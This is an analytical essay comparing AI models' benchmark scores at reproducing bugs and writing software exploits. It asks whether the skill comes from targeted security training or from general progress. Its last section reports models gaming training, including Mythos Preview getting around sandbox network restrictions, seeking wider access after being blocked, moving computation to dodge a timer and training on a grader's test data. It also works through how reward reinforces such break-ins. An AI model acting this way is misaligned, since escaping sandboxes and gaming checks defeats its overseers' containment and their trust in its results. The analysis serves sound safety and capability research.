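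Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 40% of CyberGym, which tests reproducing bugs, but only 0.2% of ExploitGym, which tests writing exploits. If all the tasks within each test were equally hard for the model, it would learn something from nearly every group of attempts at reproducing a bug, but from only about 3% of groups of attempts at writing an exploit. Developers can make learning easier by first showing the model worked examples to imitate, which Millidge also considers necessary, but a person or a stronger model has to produce those examples.

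### Training or fewer refusals in GPT-5.5-Cyber

The best-known security version of a frontier model is GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to vetted defenders. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the preview released in May 2026 as "primarily trained to be more permissive". OpenAI did not intend the preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every security test.

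The full version followed on 22 June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes it as both more permissive and more capable, and reports higher scores than GPT-5.5 on three tests. One of these, SEC-bench Pro, measures how well a model can search complex software for vulnerabilities over long periods and write inputs that trigger them. OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from training and how much from fewer refusals, or which tasks it trained the model on.

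We can at least calculate how often GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse for refusals alone to explain the gap between its score and GPT-5.5-Cyber's. Suppose the two models are equally skilled, GPT-5.5-Cyber never refuses, and GPT-5.5 refuses a fraction *r* of the tasks, with the refused tasks no harder than the rest. GPT-5.5's score is then (1 − *r*) times GPT-5.5-Cyber's.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Refusal rate that would explain the whole gain |
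|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% |

Refusals could easily account for the CyberGym gain, but to explain the ExploitGym gain, GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse 34% of the tasks, which seems too high. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the older GPT-5.4 declined only 4% of tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off. If GPT-5.5 refused at the same rate in OpenAI's comparison, refusals lowered its score by only about one point, and GPT-5.5-Cyber beat it by 13.6.

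GPT-5.5 may have been more reluctant than GPT-5.4, or may have given up early on some bugs, as Opus 4.7 often did. The filters are a less likely explanation, because GPT-5.5 solved nothing with them on, so OpenAI must have removed or relaxed them for it to score 26%. Most of the gain on ExploitGym therefore probably reflects greater skill. The May preview would be the natural control, since OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less, but OpenAI published no scores for it on these three tests.

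The way OpenAI ran the tests could also greatly affect the scores. Its ExploitGym score for the ordinary GPT-5.5 corresponds to 233 of 898 tasks, while Wang and colleagues recorded only 120 for the same model. OpenAI may have allowed more time, used better tools or counted exploits of bugs other than the assigned one. Changing the test conditions nearly doubled the score, a difference about as large as that between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberGym scores depend on the set-up too. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 83.5% when run in OpenAI's Codex tool with network access, which closes almost half the gap to GPT-5.5-Cyber. If OpenAI tested its two models under the same conditions, as seems likely, its comparison is still fair, but scores from different groups can't be compared fairly.

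The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* reports that Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, 1.8 points below GPT-5.5-Cyber. The choice of tools changed GPT-5.5's score by about as much.

Even if the ExploitGym gain comes from training, OpenAI may not have trained the model on exploits. The company presents it as a model for finding and patching flaws, and the ExploitGym result might be a side effect of training it to do that. The number of failed tasks fell by 18% to 21% on all three tests, which looks more like a broad improvement than one aimed at exploits. But if 65% of ExploitGym's bugs are exploitable and 95% of CyberGym's can be reproduced, failures on the solvable tasks fell by 35% on ExploitGym and 29% on CyberGym. On those assumptions, the improvement was somewhat larger for exploits, but not by enough to show that OpenAI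 trained on them.

### Xiaomi's training on known bugs

Xiaomi has disclosed much more about the training of MiMo-V2.6. The larger model, Pro, has about a trillion parameters, and the smaller, Flash, has 310 billion. Security made up 4% of the RL tasks, all of it practice at reproducing known bugs. At that share, about 1,000 of the 25,000 attempts in each training step were security practice. Programming made up another 68% of the tasks, and the rest were general tool use, visual design and following long contexts. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

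The table compares the two models with Xiaomi's previous Pro model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using Xiaomi's figures. All scores are percentages. DeepSWE tests models on long software projects, ProgramBench on rebuilding a program from its compiled form and documentation, and Terminal-Bench on varied command-line tasks.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
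| CyberGym | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | not given |
| SEC-bench Pro | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| DeepSWE | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| ProgramBench | 12.5 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 1.5 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 39.9 |

Success on ExploitGym rose from almost nothing to 17.8% between the two Pro models, although Xiaomi's RL tasks did not reward the model for writing exploits. The security training may have helped, but so may the much larger amount of programming training. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 1.5% to 34.9% over the same period, so steep gains from near zero were not limited to security. Xiaomi did not publish an ablation that would separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

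Flash and Pro are a better comparison because they were trained on the same mix of RL tasks. They score equally on CyberGym, which tests reproducing bugs and is the test closest to their security training, and they are only a few points apart on the programming tests. Yet Pro solved three times as many ExploitGym tasks.

A small difference at each step of a long task could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. If 65% of the bugs are exploitable and an exploit takes 12 equally hard steps, Flash fails at 18% of steps and Pro at 10%. On DeepSWE, which also requires long chains of work, Flash fails only 1.14 times as often as Pro. So Pro seems to have an advantage at exploits that barely shows up in these programming tests. Its size is a likely explanation, since a larger model can retain more detailed knowledge of how particular programs and their defences work. But we can't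 be sure size is the cause, because Pro's pretraining also differed from Flash's and Xiaomi spent more on its RL.

The CyberGym scores of 94% and 95% are not comparable with the 85.6% of GPT-5.5-Cyber, because Xiaomi corrected test cases that it considered faulty. Xiaomi also trained on bugs from the same source as CyberGym's. If the same bugs or close relatives were in both sets, the test measured how well the model had learned familiar material. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between models' scores on bugs disclosed before and after their knowledge cutoffs, which suggests that just reading about a bug makes little difference. But their comparison did not test the effect of practising on similar bugs with a reward for success, which is much more intensive exposure.

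### What smaller experiments show about transfer

Xiaomi also ran a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of security RL. It first trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate MiMo's examples of programming, office work, visual design and security. This raised the model's score on Xiaomi's own test of reproducing bugs from 5.7% to 31.3%. Xiaomi then trained the resulting model with RL on about 1,000 security tasks alone, which raised the score to 47.0%. We can credit the second gain, 15.7 points, to security practice, but the first could have come from any part of the training mixture.

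Xiaomi trained other copies of the same checkpoint on programming, office work and web design. RL closed 23% of the remaining distance to a perfect score in security, 22% in office work, 23% in web design and 17% in programming. By that measure, RL helped about as much in security as in other subjects with automatic scoring. The security score rose by more points than the others, which gained only about 8, but it also had more room to rise. Each test resembled the tasks the model had practised, so the experiment doesn't show whether security training would help with unfamiliar kinds of software or with exploits.

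Imitation without any RL can produce a large gain. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen 3.5 model with 397 billion parameters on recorded attempts at reproducing bugs, repairing them and answering questions about security. The resulting model, OpenAegis, scored 58.1% on CyberGym with an hour for each task, up from 29.6% before fine-tuning. It beat its teacher, the larger GLM 5.2 (43.3%), and Kimi K2.7 (51.7%), which is about two and a half times its size.

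OpenAegis probably surpassed its teacher because the researchers kept only the teacher's attempts that passed their checks, and because they gave the teacher a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities during those attempts. OpenAegis then followed much of that procedure without being shown it. It used one kind of systematic exploration an average of 1.3 times per task, while the original model almost never did. The training therefore worked partly by changing how the model approached the problem.

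*Mastermind* (2026) takes this idea further by using RL to train a component that chooses a strategy for reproducing a bug, while leaving the model that carries out the strategy unchanged. The premise is that some tasks are harder to plan than to execute. If so, a fairly small amount of security training could bring out skills a model gained from general training, and both sides in the dispute over Mythos Preview would be partly right. Millidge himself thinks that models have a lot of unused capacity and that RL is very good at bringing it out.

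The OpenAegis result provides little evidence about whether the training transfers beyond CyberGym. Some of the bugs used to train OpenAegis came from the same public collections as CyberGym's, and the researchers tested it on no other benchmark. They acknowledge that they have not yet evaluated its repairs or its answers to security questions as rigorously.

There is better evidence of transfer between capture-the-flag puzzles. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on only 486 successful attempts, recorded from two stronger open models. The models' scores rose by up to 11.6 percentage points on three other puzzle collections, ranging from high-school to professional level. These puzzles were new to the models but similar to the training puzzles, so the gains are evidence of transfer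 only between similar tasks.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained models on invented transcripts of puzzle-solving, since many published puzzles lack a working environment to practise in. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) concentrated on code-breaking puzzles, which are even further removed from taking control of a program's memory. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) is closer to the question because it fine-tuned models to write exploits from public vulnerability records. It also notes that researchers have no standard way of scoring exploits, and that some tests give partial credit for reaching intermediate stages. We therefore can't use a gain in one of these studies to predict how many more working exploits the same training would produce on ExploitGym.

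### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as possible, because anyone who downloaded the model could retrain it. They trained it with RL on capture-the-flag puzzles, but this hardly raised its scores, and it still trailed OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High" for cybersecurity in its risk framework, and "High" is the level at which the company adds special safeguards.

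OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the retrained model fell short of that level. OpenAI used its own training software, which it considers among the best in the field, so poor tools are an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. The limited set of puzzles is more plausible.

CTF-Dojo produced larger gains, even though its training set was also small. This may be because gpt-oss already had extensive training as an agent, while the small Qwen models still had a lot to learn about using tools and working through long tasks. Some of their improvement on security puzzles may therefore have come from becoming better agents in general. OpenAegis complicates this explanation, because it started from a much larger and more capable model and still gained 28.5 points. But Yang, Li and colleagues trained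 it for the kind of task they tested it on, and it had previously approached such tasks poorly.

Six months after the gpt-oss experiment, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. OpenAI has said that it trained this model to identify vulnerabilities, so general progress can't fully explain its skill. Still, deliberate training left gpt-oss clearly short of the High level, which a later general coding model may have reached.

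### How close open models have come

Millidge predicted that open models with similar training would probably match Mythos Preview's security skills within a year. On one test, ExploitGym, this seems to have happened in six months. Mythos Preview solved 17.5% of the tasks (157) in the spring, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved 17.8% in October. The comparison is only approximate because different groups ran the tests, and GPT-5.5's two very different scores show how much results can depend on who runs them. Frontier models had also improved by then. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3% in Xiaomi's own comparison.

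Xiaomi's results support the prediction better than they support Millidge's explanation for it. He thinks the main obstacle is building suitable training tasks and worked examples, and that model size and computing power matter less. Flash trained on the same mix of tasks as Pro and reproduced bugs just as well, but wrote far fewer exploits. This suggests that size matters, at least when the security training consists of reproducing bugs. Flash might have caught up if it had practiced writing exploits directly. Xiaomi did not test this, and neither did the other open-model studies at a comparable scale.

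The gap between MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the frontier is also much wider in exploitation than in programming. Pro is about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE and slightly ahead on ProgramBench, but it scores only about 60% as high as Sol on ExploitGym and ExploitBench. If only coding skill and practice at reproducing bugs mattered, their exploitation scores should be closer. OpenAI may have trained Sol on exploits, or Sol may have broader knowledge that the programming tests don't measure.

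Claude Opus 5's results give some reason to think that skill at writing exploits can come from general progress. Anthropic says it deliberately kept cyber tasks out of the model's training, yet in Xiaomi's comparison Opus 5 beat MiMo-V2.6-Pro on both ExploitGym (22.1% to 17.8%) and ExploitBench (70.0% to 47.9%).

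## How well do models write exploits when cyber training was avoided?

Anthropic released three Claude models, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, between May and July 2026, and says it did not deliberately train them on cybersecurity tasks. It made no such statement about Mythos 5, released in June, which makes that model the obvious comparison. The four models form a natural experiment, though an imperfect one, because they also differ in other ways, probably including size.

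Quartz (2026) described Opus 5's improvement at security as a by-product of broader progress. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presents the model's weakness at exploits as deliberate. Both accounts could be right, since general training may have improved the model's security skills while the avoidance of cyber training kept it weak at exploits.

### The scores

The table gives the results Anthropic reported in the Opus 5 card, plus some results from the Sonnet 5 card. The last column is the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed. For ExploitBench, that is (99 − 2) / (132 − 2), or 75%.

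| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed by Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | 0 | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 54.5% | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full hijacks | 0 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

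The 38.5% for Opus 4.8 is probably a mistake. In May, Anthropic wrote that the model failed to score on 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, which would mean that it scored on 38.5%. In the Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 cards, however, Anthropic reported that it scored on 61.5%. The higher figure fits better, since Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 slightly below Opus 4.8 on this test and Sonnet 5 scored on 54.5% of the targets. With the higher figure, Opus 5 still closed 97% of the gap, but it improved at finding bugs by 18 points instead of the 41 implied by the Opus 5 card.

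The test may also be unable to separate the best models by their skill at finding bugs. Mythos Preview scored on 76.7% of targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80.0%. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, scored on 78.7%, although it is much better than the others at writing exploits. These models may be about equally good at finding bugs, or few of the remaining targets may be within any model's reach. In the second case, the test would not show a real difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

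The percentages at the bottom of the table come from small counts. If two equally skilled models produced 17 hijacks in total, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would happen by chance about one time in twenty. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic averaged results over nine scenarios, so Mythos 5's 13-point lead amounts to little more than one scenario. The ExploitBench and Firefox results come from hundreds of runs, but many of those runs attack the same bugs, so the results are less certain than if each run attacked a different bug.

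### From 2 exploits to 99

The most informative comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released eight weeks apart and says it avoided training on cyber tasks. Full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which started the dispute, was similar and also took about two months. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a jump like that can happen without deliberate cyber training.

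This weakens Millidge's argument that a huge spike in one skill usually means the developer built training tasks for it. Opus 5's gains in exploit writing also came with broad gains in other skills. Anthropic describes the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, especially at agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks. Long agentic coding tasks have a lot in common with writing an exploit.

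The number of complete exploits rose about fiftyfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while the intermediate scores less than doubled, as expected from the chain argument. With reminders to keep going, Opus 4.8 demonstrated an average of 5.56 of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities per run, and Opus 5 demonstrated 10.14.

Sonnet 5, which is lower on the same curve, demonstrated an average of 4.18 capabilities per run, up from 3.07 for Sonnet 4.6, but wrote no complete exploit on any of the tests. On Firefox it gained control of a processor register, an important intermediate step, in 33 of 250 trials, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.6. So a general improvement can raise the intermediate scores a little without producing any complete exploits, and counting only complete exploits would hide that gain.

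Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6 on one test, CyberGym, where it reproduced 52.7% of the known bugs, compared with 65.2%. It failed to cause any crash in 35% of the tasks, while Sonnet 4.6 failed in 21% and Opus 4.8 in about 4%. Yet on OSS-Fuzz, where a model gets no description of a bug, Sonnet 5 found crashes in 54.5% of targets, compared with 31.6% for Sonnet 4.6. A model that has become better at finding bugs without hints is unlikely to have become worse at finding them with hints, so it seems more likely that Sonnet 5 stopped early, declined some tasks or worked poorly with the tools in CyberGym. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, and it ran some of the OSS-Fuzz tests with an older scaffold, which makes the comparison less reliable.

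### Compared with Mythos Preview

Opus 5 performs about as well on ExploitBench as Mythos Preview, the model the dispute is about. With reminders, Opus 5 demonstrated an average of 10.14 capabilities per run and Mythos Preview demonstrated 9.90. When Anthropic pooled three runs on each bug, Opus 5 demonstrated 70% of the capabilities and Mythos Preview demonstrated 69%.

Opus 5 may have had an advantage because Anthropic let it run for up to 12 hours per attempt instead of the benchmark's usual 5, and it isn't clear whether Mythos Preview had the same extension in the spring. Opus 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on the other tests. It completed 4 OSS-Fuzz hijacks, compared with Mythos Preview's 12, and wrote full Firefox exploits in 52.4% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview.

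Even so, by July a model that reportedly had no deliberate cyber training could do much of what had made Mythos Preview remarkable in April. This is good evidence that general training can produce the skill. It is weaker evidence about how Mythos Preview acquired it, because practice at writing exploits could have brought a less capable model to the same level of skill a few months before general training alone would.

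### Why 75% is not the share due to general progress

The last column of the table would show the share of Mythos 5's skill that general progress explains only if Opus 5 were the same as Mythos 5 in every respect except cyber training. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote 221 exploits and Opus 5 wrote 131. Opus 5's score is a rough guess at how many Mythos 5 would have written without security training. If the true number is 200, any security training Mythos 5 received added only 21 exploits, but if it is 100, the training added 121.

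The guess is probably too low, because Opus 5 seems to be slightly weaker than Mythos 5 in general, so some of the remaining gap would also come from general ability. Anthropic considers Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and ahead on some general tests, but not more capable overall. On the other hand, incidental practice from ordinary coding tasks may have helped Opus 5 close part of the gap.

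The result also depends a lot on the starting point. The calculation measures progress from Opus 4.8, so it doesn't count the 22 Firefox exploits that Opus 4.8 could already write as general progress, even though Anthropic avoided cyber training for that model too. On CyScenarioBench, Opus 5 closes 41% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, but it reaches 72% of Mythos 5's score if we measure from zero. On Firefox, the figure rises only from 55% to 59%.

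Measuring success as odds on a logarithmic scale, instead of as a rate, changes the ExploitBench figure most. Opus 5 then closed 91% of the gap, because this scale gives much more weight to a rise from almost no successes to one in four than to a rise from one in four to one in three. The Firefox figure stays at about 55%, and the CyScenarioBench figure rises slightly, to 45%. The percentage would therefore depend on the scale even if the two models were perfectly matched.

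### Taking the last step

The scores show fairly clearly that Opus 5 falls behind in the later stage of an exploit. On the Firefox test, it often gains control of a processor register but doesn't go on to run its own code. The last column below gives full exploits as a share of the trials that reached at least register control.

| Model | At least register control | Full exploit | Share converted |
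|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 88 | 3 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 217 | 177 | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 5 got control of a register almost as often as Mythos 5 but finished the exploit much less often. This suggests that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 in the early stages of exploitation as well as at finding bugs, and is weaker mainly near the end. Anthropic interprets the result as Opus 5 being nearly as good at "vulnerability finding", but that fits the test less well because the test supplies the crashes and register control is already a stage of exploitation.

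Practice that rewards working exploits would probably teach this last stage, so the pattern fits the idea that Mythos 5 had such practice. But Mythos 5 could also be better at recognising which crash is worth pursuing. If it relies on the same few bugs that Mythos Preview did, its lead of 90 exploits over Opus 5 may come from exploiting one or two good bugs very reliably rather than from broader skill. Its lead is smaller on ExploitBench, which assigns one of 41 bugs to each run.

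On ExploitGym, Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but falls behind with a six-hour limit, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. This looks more like a difference in persistence, or in how many ideas a model can try before it runs out, than a lack of exploitation knowledge, which we might expect to hold Opus 5 back from the start. However, the bugs that both models exploit within two hours are presumably the easier ones, so specialised knowledge may also start to matter in the extra hours.

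### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5 on its three simulated networks and concluded that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. This appears to contradict Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 is far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities.

| Simulated network | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed | 8 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
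| Doing Life, furthest step of 23 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Cooling Tower, completed | never | never | 3 of 10 attempts |

Opus 5's small lead on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence that it is the better model. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would still complete at least eight of ten attempts about 17% of the time. On "Doing Life", Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model, but it was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On "Cooling Tower", it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 and fewer than Mythos Preview. These results support AISI's conclusion that the three models are similar.

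The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different skills. An attacker on AISI's networks rarely if ever has to turn a new memory bug into code execution, so a model can be weak at the last stage of a browser exploit and still take over such a network. AISI judges that all three models can attack small, weakly secured company networks once they are inside.

General training therefore seems to be enough for this kind of attack. Mythos 5 gained no visible advantage from its greater skill at exploits, whatever the source of that skill. A low score for Opus 4.8 on "The Last Ones" would show that the ability rose sharply between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, neither of which had deliberate cyber training. But the findings that Anthropic reproduces in the card mention Opus 4.8 only on "Cooling Tower", where it completed fewer steps on average than Opus 5.

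CyScenarioBench also measures long operations, but Opus 5 scored well below Mythos 5 on it, 33.7% to 47.0%. Unlike AISI's networks, its scenarios include monitoring that responds to the attacker, so Mythos 5 may be better at working against active defenses. But the benchmark has only nine scenarios, so the difference could also come from one or two that happened to suit Mythos 5.

### Other explanations for the gap

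Mythos 5 is probably larger than Opus 5, since Anthropic places the Mythos class above the Opus class, though it doesn't publish the size of either. The gap between Xiaomi's two MiMo-V2.6 models suggests that size alone could produce the pattern in the table. As with Xiaomi's pair, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are level at triggering bugs, but Mythos 5 completes about three times as many exploits (here, OSS-Fuzz hijacks). A difference in the choice of security tasks can't explain the gap between Xiaomi's models, so the similar gap between Anthropic's isn't strong evidence that Mythos 5 had security training.

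Write-ups of the patched V8 and Firefox bugs in these tests may have helped Opus 5, whose training data runs to May 2026 and could have included them. Mythos 5 came out more than six weeks earlier and probably had less of this text in its training data. Opus 5 closed 75% of the gap on ExploitBench and 55% on Firefox, where fixes for the bugs are public. On OSS-Fuzz, where the software is fully patched and public write-ups are much less likely, it closed only 31% of the gap in full hijacks. We would expect this order if the write-ups helped, but the tests differ in many other ways, and the OSS-Fuzz figure is based on 17 hijacks. Earlier results on CyberGym also suggested that training on text about a bug makes little difference.

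Opus 5 could also have gained exploit-writing skill from synthetic data. Mythos Preview existed more than three months before Opus 5's release, so it could have been one of the unnamed models that wrote training examples for Opus 5. The OpenAegis result suggests that imitating a strong model's security work can have a large effect. If Opus 5 was trained this way, its scores would overstate what general training achieves, but there is no evidence that it was.

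A more basic problem is that Mythos 5 may not have had targeted training either. A natural experiment needs a group that received the treatment, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Mythos 5 did. The table is consistent with both possibilities. If Mythos 5 had no security training, the whole gap comes from size, data and other differences, and general progress explains the skill of both models. If it did, some of the 90 additional Firefox exploits probably come from that training.

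The most useful result involves only Opus 5, which wrote 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 trials. If Anthropic left cyber tasks out of its training, as the company says, then a model can do this without deliberate practice. But only Anthropic's word supports that claim about training. The outside checks on its ExploitBench results and AISI's own tests covered what the models can do, not what went into their training.

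Outside testers can form suspicions about a model's training from its scores, but they can't confirm them. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at a task that involves training a small language model as quickly as possible. In comments that Anthropic reproduces in the model's card, METR could say only that it is "plausible" that the training was optimised for similar tasks, even though it had more access than the public and was looking at one specific skill.

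### What the reduction achieved in Opus 4.7

Opus 5's gap in exploitation would also mean something different if Anthropic had suppressed the skill as well as declining to teach it. Anthropic had experimented with suppression in Opus 4.7, and results from before and after that model give some idea of the effect.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, known bugs reproduced | 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% |
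| ExploitGym, through the assigned bug | 15 | 7 | |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities with reminders | | 3.66 | 5.45 |
| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | | 3 | 22 |
| OSS-Fuzz, best result | | 0.8 on 3 targets | 0.6 on 1 target |

The reduction did not make Opus 4.7 noticeably worse at reproducing known bugs, though it may have slowed improvement. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it revised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score from 67% to 73.8% because it had updated the software that runs the test. Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.6's revised result, and Opus 4.8 then scored about six points higher.

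The evidence of an effect on exploitation is slightly stronger. Opus 4.7 solved fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks as Opus 4.6, although it was the better general model. Without reminders, it demonstrated an average of 3.46 capabilities per run on ExploitBench, barely more than the 3.37 of Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic's less capable line. Opus 4.7 got worse at exploitation but stayed level at reproducing bugs, as we would expect if a narrowly aimed reduction had worked.

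This evidence is not conclusive. Two equally skilled models would split 22 ExploitGym successes at least as unevenly as 15 to 7 about 13% of the time. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a bug was unexploitable, so some of the effect may be on how long it tries. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.7 did slightly better than Opus 4.8 at the upper levels, because it managed to write a chosen value to a chosen memory location on three targets and Opus 4.8 did so on none. Anthropic considers the two models roughly equivalent on that test.

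To measure the effect properly, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction. Briefly fine-tuning Opus 4.7 on exploits would also help. If its scores then rose quickly, that would mean the reduction had mostly hidden a skill the model still had.

Opus 4.8 came six weeks after Opus 4.7 and wrote seven times as many Firefox exploits. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, which leaves open whether it also tried to reduce the skill again. The answer affects how to interpret the jump from 2 ExploitBench exploits with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5. If Anthropic suppressed the skill in Opus 4.8 but not in Opus 5, some of the jump comes from ending the suppression, and general progress contributed less than it appears. If it suppressed the skill in Opus 5 as well, general progress could have produced more than 99 exploits without the suppression.

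### Mythos 5.1

The gap widened again on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. On the same tests, Mythos 5.1 wrote 222 full exploits in 410 ExploitBench runs, 245 in 250 Firefox trials, and 17 full hijacks on OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic doesn't say in the card's summary, training description or introduction to the cyber tests whether it trained the model on security tasks.

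When the comparison model became Mythos 5.1, the share of the gap that Opus 5 closed fell from 75% to 44% on ExploitBench and from 55% to 49% on Firefox, although Opus 5 had not changed. The percentages describe its distance from Anthropic's most recently released model, which is another reason not to treat them as a measure of general progress.

Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 at exploitation but not at finding crashes. This could be a sign of exploit practice, but the gain looks modest when we count intermediate steps. With reminders, the number of complete exploits rose by 68%, while the average number of ExploitBench capabilities rose by 17%, from 10.80 to 12.61. Anthropic also reports improvements on most of its general tests, with some of the largest in technical command-line work and long agent tasks. Exploit writing uses these skills, so a modest general improvement could have produced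 much of the increase.

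## Could models have learned by breaking out of their own training environments?

A developer can keep every cybersecurity task out of training and still reward a model for small break-ins if the ordinary coding and office tasks have loopholes. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found such loopholes during training. Some outside researchers think this incidental practice helps explain why the model became so good at writing exploits.

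### How a loophole becomes a lesson

Suppose a model has to repair a program inside a sandbox with no internet access, and the repair is too hard for it. Most of its attempts fail, but in one it gets around the network restriction, downloads a file that reveals the answer and earns full marks. Training then makes every step in that attempt more likely, including bypassing the restriction.

How strongly training reinforces a break-in depends on the other attempts at the same task. In a simplified version of the training method GRPO, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If the break-in is the only success among 16 attempts, its advantage is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94. If 12 of the other attempts succeed without breaking in, it is 1 − 13/16, or about 0.19. In this version, a break-in counts five times as much on a task the model can't otherwise do as on one it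 usually solves. GRPO as first published also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which raises the ratio to about eight.

The reward clearly makes a model more likely to get round the restriction, but it may not make the model better at doing so, because the model may already have known how.

*From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, a post by a machine-learning researcher who calls it informed speculation, argues that models that cheat in training also get better at writing exploits. A model that cheats on a training task has found and violated an assumption its designers made, and the post describes finding a zero-day as the same pattern of thought. It also suggests that Anthropic ran more RL on code than anyone had before, which would have given the model many chances to practise.

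Some of the post's examples are weak evidence that models learned to write exploits by breaking out of their training environments. In one, Mythos Preview moved its computation to where the timer didn't count it. In another, it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic reported both among its evaluations of the model. An evaluation doesn't change the model, so these cases show what it was inclined to do but can't have been how it learned. A third example, rerunning the same code until a measurement came out well, requires no security skill.

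The post also draws on a theory from Anthropic's researchers, who suggest that a model trained on a behaviour takes on the character of someone who would behave that way. For instance, models trained to write insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations. But that evidence is about traits such as malice and flattery. It is plausible, then, that rewarding break-ins makes a model inclined to break in, but there is little evidence here on whether the model gets better at it.

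### What Anthropic found in the training transcripts

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers read some of the summaries and transcripts.

| Behaviour | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Tried to get round network restrictions to reach the internet | about 0.05% |
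| Succeeded | about 0.01% |
| Gained or sought wider access inside its environment after being blocked | about 0.2% |

So about one in five attempts to reach the internet succeeded. The model used the access to download data that gave it a shortcut, and in every case Anthropic saw, it did so only to complete its task. The last row includes cases where the model recovered information that was deliberately hidden from it in the task. Instructions to avoid such behaviour did not always work.

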